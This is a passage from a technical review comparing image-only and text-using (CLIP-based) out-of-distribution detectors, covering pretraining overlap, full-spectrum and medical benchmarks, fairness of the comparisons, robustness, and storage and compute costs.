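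Image-only detectors may also have encountered the "unknown" classes before if their encoders were pretrained on large image collections. This problem is even more serious for SSB-hard, because its classes come from ImageNet-21k. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21k has learned many of those classes from labelled examples and has probably seen some of the test images. An encoder such as DINOv2 learns without labels or captions, but its training images may still include the same kinds of object.

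Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by separating the NINCO classes that belong to an ImageNet-21k class from those that don't. They report results for six architectures with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much pretraining lowered the average FPR95 across these six pairs.

| Score | Classes not in ImageNet-21k | Classes in ImageNet-21k |
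|---|---|---|
| MSP | 7.5 points | 14.2 points |
| Mahalanobis | 17.7 points | 10.4 points |

MSP gained more on classes that the pretraining labels covered (right-hand column), as expected if pretraining helped only by revealing the unknown classes. But the Mahalanobis score gained more on classes that the labels didn't cover, so better features in general seem to explain much of its improvement. The comparison is rough because one group has 9 classes and the other 55, and the groups differ in difficulty. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the groups in the effect of pretraining.

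Exposure to a class during pretraining doesn't guarantee its detection either. A vision transformer that classifies images into the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals "fur seal". The Mahalanobis detector that accepted 98% of them also used a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its pretraining labels included the distinction it needed, but its class averages covered only the 1,000 known classes.

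### Accepting known classes in a new style

A standard test takes its ID images from the same source as the training images, so a detector can do well by rejecting anything with an unfamiliar style. Full-spectrum testing removes this advantage by adding covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side. For example, if dogs are a known class and wolves are not, the detector has to accept a blurred photograph or a painting of a dog and reject a sharp photograph of a wolf.

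OpenOOD v1.5 takes these additional images from three sources. ImageNet-C contains 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, and the benchmark uses 10,000 of its images. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the classes in other styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of photographs of all 1,000 classes. The OOD sets stay the same, so any change in AUROC comes from the ID images.

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. With a ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD images. Training on artificially altered images helped. One such method, AugMix, raised the full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC of one feature-based score from 61.2% to 69.7%. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies the same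 test to CLIP with learned prompts.

Whether a detector should accept all of these images is debatable. The OpenOOD researchers argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown, and that rejecting such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. But the ResNet-50 classified only 54.4% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76.2% of the standard one. A user who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers may prefer a detector that rejects some of the altered images, especially those the classifier gets wrong. Rejecting them lowers full-spectrum AUROC, which counts every altered image as ID even if the classifier mislabels it.

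### A test on medical images

Medical imaging can call for the opposite rule. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) also uses the term "full-spectrum", but requires the detector to reject covariate-shifted images. If a hospital built a system for X-rays and somebody submits a CT scan, the system should pass the scan to a suitable model, even if the scan shows a disease the system covers.

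Their test covers three fields, each with two known classes:

| Field | Known classes | Semantic shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Normal, diabetic retinopathy | Glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration | Images from an ultrawide-field camera |
| Chest | Normal and pneumonia X-rays | COVID-19 pneumonia | CT scans |
| Tissue | Benign lung tissue, adenocarcinoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Colon tissue |

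Most of the groups contain 300 images. A further 300 ImageNet photographs serve as far-OOD images.

Ju and colleagues compared general and specialised medical models and chose one for each field: FLAIR for eyes, UniMed-CLIP for chests and QuiltNet for tissue. They tested MCM without training and LoCoOp with 50 training images. They also proposed more detailed prompts, written by a language model. These prompts name the disease, the organ, the type of image and visible signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels of the retina. The table shows AUROC.

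| Field | OOD images | MCM | MCM, detailed prompts | LoCoOp | LoCoOp, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Semantic shift | 53.9% | 66.7% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| Eye | Covariate shift | 42.4% | 87.7% | 52.3% | 62.4% |
| Eye | ImageNet | 76.4% | 82.4% | 92.1% | 88.3% |
| Chest | Semantic shift | 53.7% | 71.1% | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| Chest | Covariate shift | 75.9% | 82.5% | 71.2% | 82.9% |
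| Chest | ImageNet | 62.9% | 35.1% | 45.7% | 44.2% |
| Tissue | Semantic shift | 55.9% | 63.0% | 55.6% | 69.5% |
| Tissue | Covariate shift | 39.8% | 37.5% | 57.2% | 49.9% |
| Tissue | ImageNet | 51.9% | 59.3% | 63.1% | 66.7% |

MCM is barely better than chance at detecting diseases outside the list. The detailed prompts helped with semantic shift in all three fields but were inconsistent elsewhere. In the chest test, they lowered MCM's AUROC on ImageNet photographs to 35.1%, so the detector usually scored an ordinary photograph as more typical of the known classes than a chest X-ray. A simpler version of the prompts gave only 13.3%. Ju and colleagues observed that some medical models put nearly all natural images into one class with high confidence. More training images made little difference. With detailed prompts on eye images, LoCoOp's AUROC for semantic shift was 73.5% with 10 images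 and 74.1% with 50.

A general-purpose CLIP model showed the reverse pattern. It could hardly tell the medical classes apart, but it separated ImageNet photographs from medical images with an AUROC above 99%. This fits the concern about pretraining, since the model trained on the broadest range of ordinary photographs was the best at rejecting them. However, the medical models differ from the general-purpose model in other ways, and further training on medical images may have made them worse at representing other kinds of images.

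How to interpret the covariate-shift rows also depends on what the user wants. Detailed prompts raised MCM's AUROC on ultrawide-field eye images from 42.4% to 87.7%, which Ju and colleagues count as a large improvement. Under OpenOOD's rule, these images would count as ID because they show the known classes. An ideal detector would then give them the same scores as ordinary eye images, for an AUROC of about 50%, and MCM's 87.7% would mean that it wrongly rejects many of them.

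## Image-only and text-using detectors compared

Published comparisons of image-only and text-using detectors often use a different encoder for each, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of text. Even with a shared encoder, the image-only detector may have a million labelled images while the text-using detector has only class names. A fair test therefore requires that both detectors use the same encoder and have the same information about known and unknown classes, apart from the class names.

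Few experiments come close to this. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) kept one CLIP encoder fixed and varied the detector's input. The table sorts this experiment and the other main comparisons by what was available to the image-only and text-using detectors.

| Comparison | Same encoder | ID images | Labels | Outlier words |
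|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues: MCM and Mahalanobis | Yes | Mahalanobis only | Mahalanobis only | Neither |
| Ming and colleagues: MCM and a trained linear layer | Yes | Linear layer only | Linear layer only | Neither |
| Zhao and colleagues: DINOv2 with kNN and CLIP-type models | No | Wherever the score is kNN | Not for kNN | Neither |
| Lee and colleagues: ordinary classifiers and CLIP | No | Classifiers only | Classifiers only | CLIP only |
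| Adaloglou and colleagues: names, images or labels | Yes | Varied | Varied | Neither |

Comparing detectors that use equal information isn't always the right test for a user. Someone who has only a list of class names can't run kNN, which needs training images. If the user already has a labelled training set, a zero-shot detector has to beat the image-only detectors that use it.

### Four scores on CLIP features

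Ming and colleagues tested MCM and three image-only scores on ImageNet-1k using CLIP-B/16's image encoder. For MSP and energy, they froze the encoder and trained a linear layer on labelled images. The table shows the average AUROC on the four usual OOD sets.

| Score | What it uses from the ID set | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 73.14% |
| MSP | Labelled images | 82.04% |
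| MCM | Class names | 90.77% |
| Energy | Labelled images | 92.26% |

MCM did much better than two of the image-only scores but worse than the third, energy. Energy was better on each of the four sets, with an average FPR95 of 35.9%, compared with 42.7% for MCM. With the larger CLIP-L/14, energy again had the lower average, 29.4% against 38.2%, although MCM was slightly better on SUN. The experiment therefore supports MCM as a detector that needs no training, but it doesn't show that class names are more informative than labelled images.

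Other papers give different values for energy on CLIP-B/16. Zhao and colleagues report the same average FPR95 for MSP as Ming and colleagues, 59.9%, but report 56.6% for energy instead of 35.9%. Their energy entries for Places and Textures are identical in both metrics, so one may be a copying error, but a single wrong entry can't explain the 20-point difference in the average.

Adaloglou and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and their results agree better with the original. On iNaturalist, SUN and Textures, their linear layer with energy had an average FPR95 of 41.9%, compared with 49.3% for MCM. Energy's FPR95 was about seven points lower than MCM's in both studies, but the absolute values differ. For MCM on iNaturalist, Ming and colleagues reported 30.9%, while Adaloglou and colleagues measured 52.2%. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute this difference to different CLIP weights, so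 two papers that both name CLIP-B/16 may have used different encoders.

Ming and colleagues fine-tuned vision transformers on ImageNet and compared them with MCM models of the same sizes. MCM had a lower FPR95 at both the base size (42.7% against 45.1%) and the large size (38.2% against 43.7%). The researchers took this as evidence that joint image-text embeddings improve detection. However, although the architectures matched, the fine-tuned transformers started from different weights, so MCM's advantage could also come from CLIP's much larger pretraining collection.

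### Similar classes and misleading backgrounds

The abstract of the MCM paper reports a 13.1-point advantage over purely visual features on semantically similar classes. That comparison uses ImageNet-10 as the known classes, ImageNet-20 as the unknown classes, and Mahalanobis as the image-only score. The table adds the reverse test, a test with misleading backgrounds, and results for MSP after fine-tuning on labelled images. All values are AUROC.

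| Known classes | OOD images | Mahalanobis | MSP, fine-tuned | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 85.60% | 98.31% | 98.71% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 89.94% | 97.70% | 98.09% |
| Waterbirds | Same backgrounds, other objects | 99.55% | 90.99% | 98.36% |

Against MSP, MCM's lead on the similar classes shrinks to 0.4 points in both directions. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, MSP even had a slightly lower FPR95, 12.5% against 12.9%. A list of names still did as well as training on labelled photographs, which is notable. But a trained image-only classifier could evidently tell these classes apart too, so the 13-point gap mostly reflects a weak Mahalanobis score.

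In the Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird tends to match the type of background. The OOD images show the same backgrounds with something other than a bird in front, such as a boat on water. Fine-tuning exposes a classifier to this correlation, and MSP applied to the fine-tuned classifier accepted 39.6% of the OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold. MCM, which doesn't use the training images, accepted 5.9%.

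The Mahalanobis detector did best, with an FPR95 of 2.2%. Fitting it to the training photographs doesn't change the encoder. In this test, training on the misleading photographs caused the damage, and an image-only detector could avoid it.

### Whether a better distance score changes the result

Ming and colleagues used the original Mahalanobis distance, which can fail badly when feature lengths are irregular. Müller and Hein found that rescaling features to length one, as Mahalanobis++ does, lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 43.2% to 28.1% on a ViT-B/16 that had started as a CLIP model. With this change, the Mahalanobis method went from slightly worse than MSP to better than everything else they tried on that network. On three larger models with image-text pretraining, the same change lowered FPR95 by only four to six points.

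The 73.14% in the MCM paper is therefore probably a poor estimate of what CLIP's image features can do. But this evidence is indirect, because Müller and Hein tested a ViT-B/16 that had been trained further on labelled images, which changes the features.

Adaloglou and colleagues tested detectors on unmodified features from CLIP ViT-G, an encoder with 1.8 billion parameters. They used two OOD sets, NINCO and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images from ImageNet-21k classes outside the usual 1,000. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88.1% on ImageNet-O and 81.5% on NINCO, close to MCM's 88.1% and 83.4%. Relative Mahalanobis beat MCM on both sets, with 92.4% and 89.3%, without training any weights.

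The gap of nearly 18 points between MCM and Mahalanobis is therefore not a general property of CLIP's features. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain on CLIP-B/16, because the later test used a much larger encoder and different OOD images. Running Mahalanobis++ on the features that Ming and colleagues used would measure this directly.

### Names, images and labels with one encoder

Adaloglou and colleagues also proposed a method between the two families, pseudo-label probing (PLP). The user needs class names and unlabelled ID images:

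1. Encode the class names and all the images with CLIP.
2. Label each image with the name it matches best.
3. Train a linear layer on the image embeddings to predict these labels.
4. Score new images with the energy of the layer's logits.

The detector uses text only to sort the training images into classes. After step 2, it no longer needs the text encoder and works like an image-only detector.

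The table shows AUROC with CLIP ViT-G. "Nearest image" is the highest cosine similarity between the test image and any ID training image.

| What the detector receives | Method | CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as OOD | ImageNet, with NINCO as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images | Nearest image | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Class names | MCM | 94.2% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
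| Unlabelled images and names | PLP with energy | 95.0% | 91.4% | 88.7% |
| Labelled images | Relative Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| Labelled images | Linear layer with energy | 96.3% | 92.9% | 90.4% |

On ImageNet, detection using a list of class names worked about as well as detection using 1.28 million unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100, the names worked clearly better. Using both names and images raised AUROC on NINCO by about five points over using either alone, and true labels added less than two points more. Text was therefore most useful in this experiment as a substitute for labels, and a user who has labels gains nothing from switching to MCM.

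Adaloglou and colleagues did not include a detector that used negative labels or one that combined labelled images with text at test time. Their results therefore compare images with class names and don't show the most that text can add. Wang and colleagues later found that adding average images to the class names improved MCM on ImageNet-100, which suggests that images and text partly complement each other.

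The advantage of using text labels on NINCO hardly depends on encoder size. The next table gives AUROC with NINCO as the OOD set.

| CLIP image encoder | Names (MCM) | Names and unlabelled images (PLP) | Labelled images (linear layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 72.4% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| ViT-L | 78.5% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| ViT-H | 83.0% | 84.9% | 89.8% |
| ViT-G | 83.4% | 88.7% | 90.4% |

Labels improved results by seven to eight points at every encoder size. On SUN, however, MCM beat the linear layer by about two points with the two smaller encoders and lost to it with the two larger ones.

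Moving from ViT-B to ViT-G raised MCM's AUROC by 11 points, more than replacing names with labels did. When detectors use different encoders, it is therefore easy to attribute an improvement to text when it comes from the encoder. The reverse mistake is also possible. Three networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k without any text reached 95.2% to 95.9% on NINCO with a linear layer, although they are far smaller than ViT-G. Some of this advantage may come from ImageNet-21k labels that cover the classes treated as unknown, as with the other results for such networks.

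### DINOv2 and CLIP-type encoders

Zhao and colleagues compared several encoders of the same size without fine-tuning them. With kNN and a bank of ImageNet training images, DINOv2 had an average FPR95 of 29.27% on the usual four OOD sets, while SigLIP had 54.23%. For SigLIP and the other CLIP-type models, they reported the best of four generic scores: MSP, maximum logit, energy and kNN. The 25-point difference shows that DINOv2's features work better with generic scores, but it is little evidence about detectors designed around text.

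The same paper lists several of those detectors, and DINOv2's advantage largely disappears against them. CLIPN had an FPR95 of 31.1%, and LSN, another method with learned negative prompts, had 30.2%. Both are slightly worse than DINOv2's 29.3% but have a slightly better AUROC. NegPrompt's original result of 23.0% is clearly better than DINOv2's, but a later rerun gave 37.3%, which would be clearly worse. NegLabel, which uses no ID images, also had a lower FPR95 than DINOv2, at 25.4%.

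DINOv2, which uses only images, wrongly accepted 3.0% of the iNaturalist images, compared with 6.3% for NegPrompt, which also uses text. The two were level on Textures, and DINOv2 was 13 to 15 percentage points worse on SUN and Places. Many Places images contain known objects, so the results there are hard to interpret.

Zhao and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.17% for SigLIP on the harder sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO. Their tables don't include these sets, and the DINOv2 figure looks too low. If it is right, DINOv2's FPR95 on NINCO is at most 17.8%. DINOv2 without fine-tuning would then beat the best NINCO result among Müller and Hein's 44 models, 18.4%, which came from a much larger network with a stronger score. It would also have done far better on these two sets than on the four easier ones. The 8.9% may be a misprint and needs independent confirmation.

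In another experiment in the same paper, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 random classes from the Open Images collection as the known classes and built two OOD sets. One contains 1,000 other random classes, and the other contains classes that share a broader category with the known ones. The table for this experiment gives FPR95 values.

| Detector | Random unknown classes | Related unknown classes |
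|---|---|---|
| MCM | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| CLIPN | 10.1% | 30.2% |
| LSN | 9.9% | 29.9% |
| kNN, network pretrained on ImageNet | 15.0% | 33.2% |
| kNN, DINOv2 | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Energy, DINOv2 | 50.2% | 64.1% |

DINOv2 with kNN leads LSN by less than two points on the random classes and by almost 13 on the related ones. Zhao and colleagues explain that a caption describes a picture as a whole, so learning from captions gives CLIP little pressure to retain fine visual details. DINOv2's training includes predicting hidden parts of an image, which requires such details. This explanation fits the result, but the lead on related classes is much smaller in AUROC, 96.4% against 95.8%. Good features also aren't enough on their own, since DINOv2 with energy was worse than MCM (last row).

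The feature experts method was applied to both CLIP, using CLIPN's text-based score, and DINOv2, using kNN. On ImageNet-1k, the DINOv2 version had the lower FPR95, 17.0% against 20.0%. On ImageNet-100, the CLIP version's was slightly lower, 7.4% against 8.1%. Neither was consistently better when both versions had labelled images and similar training.

### A general claim for text

Lee and colleagues make the broadest claim for text, namely that detectors built on vision-language models are superior to single-modality ones. They express it as

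D(VLM) ≥ min{D(image only), D(text only)},

where D measures how well a system detects OOD images. This is a very weak condition. A system with only a text encoder never receives the image, so it can't do better than chance. If an image-only detector reaches 95%, the inequality holds for any vision-language detector that reaches 50%. To express an advantage, the formula would need the maximum in place of the minimum. Lee and colleagues do go on to assert that the vision-language detector at least matches the image-only one, but this doesn't follow from the inequality and rests on their experiments.

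The text-using detector is MCM with extra phrases, such as "an unrelated object", added to the denominator. It uses as many of these phrases as there are class names. With CLIP-B/16, it had an average FPR95 of 32.9% and an AUROC of 92.6% on the usual four OOD sets. The best image-only baseline, the maximum logit of a ResNet-50, had an FPR95 of 52.6% and an AUROC of 87.8%.

The image-only baselines are MSP, maximum logit, energy and ODIN, on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. None uses CLIP's own image encoder or a distance score. Stronger scores for a ResNet-50 had existed for years, and on the same four collections, ReAct (31.4%) and ASH-S (22.8%) had a lower FPR95 than CLIP does here. These scores transfer poorly to other networks, but their results refute a general claim that CLIP outperforms image-only detectors on this benchmark.

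Lee and colleagues also ran their detector on six vision-language models. The average FPR95 ranged from 29.3% with ALIGN, a model from Google similar to CLIP, to 36.3% with a convolutional CLIP. A low average can hide a serious weakness on one dataset. For example, ALIGN accepted only 4.6% of the iNaturalist images but 60.7% of the Textures images.

### Image noise, wording and deliberate attacks

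Text may also affect how a detector responds to disturbances. Lee and colleagues added noise and blur of increasing strength to both ID and OOD images. AUROC stayed nearly level for most kinds of disturbance and fell most noticeably with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They tested only the CLIP detector this way. An image-only detector on the same encoder might be just as stable, so the result doesn't show that text causes the stability.

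They then changed the wording of the class prompts with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, while keeping the additional phrases the same. AUROC tended to fall as the new prompts moved further from the originals in CLIP's text space, with a moderate correlation of about −0.42. In a linear fit, distance would account for about 18% of the variation in AUROC, so a small change in wording can lower AUROC even when a large one does not.

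The correlation doesn't measure how many points a user could lose, but other experiments give some idea. Averaging five templates lowered MCM's FPR95 on ImageNet by about three points, while in the medical tests by Ju and colleagues, more detailed prompts changed AUROC by well over ten points, sometimes downward. Wording seems to matter more when the subject is specialised.

The choice of additional phrases also affects detection. When Lee and colleagues added the name of the broader category, such as "pet" for a list of pet breeds, detection became much worse on all four specialised datasets they tried. "Pet" fits every known breed, so it competes with the correct name. The best length for the additional phrases also varied with the OOD set. Lee and colleagues describe the detectors as vulnerable to corrupted text too, but they base this on varying the length and vocabulary of the phrases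 and did not test deliberate attacks on the text.

A detector that withstands random noise can still fail when an image is deliberately altered. Adaloglou and colleagues took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as OOD and adjusted their pixels in 250 small steps, until CLIP ViT-G gave each one nearly the same embedding as a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image. The pictures looked almost unchanged to a person. The AUROC of the nearest-image score fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, and that of MCM fell from 94.2% to 49.5%. Using text labels didn't help, because both detectors depend on the same image embedding.

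### Computing, storage and changes to the class list

The encoder largely determines how fast a detector runs. On one graphics card, Adaloglou and colleagues measured 1,382 images per second for ViT-B/16 and 78 for ViT-G. Switching to the larger encoder adds far more time than switching between most of the detection scores.

The table shows the estimated storage each detector needs for ImageNet, assuming embeddings of 512 numbers, as in CLIP-B/16, and four bytes per number. A straightforward implementation uses each stored number about once per test image, so the sizes also indicate the relative amount of computation needed to score an image.

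| Detector | Stored data | Size | To add a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 1,000 text embeddings | 2 MB | Encode the name |
| Linear layer with energy | 1,000 sets of weights | 2 MB | Label photographs and retrain the layer |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 averages and a covariance matrix | 3 MB | Label photographs and update the statistics |
| NegLabel | 11,000 text embeddings | 23 MB | Encode the name and select the negative labels again |
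| kNN | 1.28 million image embeddings | 2.6 GB | Add photographs to the bank |

Only kNN needs more storage than the encoder, which is about 340 MB for a ViT-B/16. Mahalanobis has to invert a covariance matrix, but with 512 features this is a small calculation that the user performs once. Ming and colleagues argue that this step is computationally demanding, but their more serious objection for small datasets is that the estimate becomes inaccurate.

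Setting up an image-only detector takes longer because every ID image must be encoded. At the measured speeds, encoding the ImageNet training set would take about 15 minutes with ViT-B/16 and four and a half hours with ViT-G, not counting file loading. MCM only has to encode 1,000 short texts. For most users, though, collecting and labelling the photographs is likely to take much more work than processing them.

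Ming and colleagues also point out that a single CLIP model can serve many tasks, since each task needs only its own list of class names. Image-only detectors share this advantage if they leave the encoder unchanged. For example, one copy of DINOv2 can serve several tasks, each with its own bank of images. A detector that depends on fine-tuning the encoder needs a separate model for each task.

Class names are most convenient when the list of classes changes often, whether classes are added or removed. To remove cats, an MCM user deletes one embedding, while a kNN user has to find every cat photograph in the bank, which is difficult if the images have no labels. Both then have to recheck the threshold.
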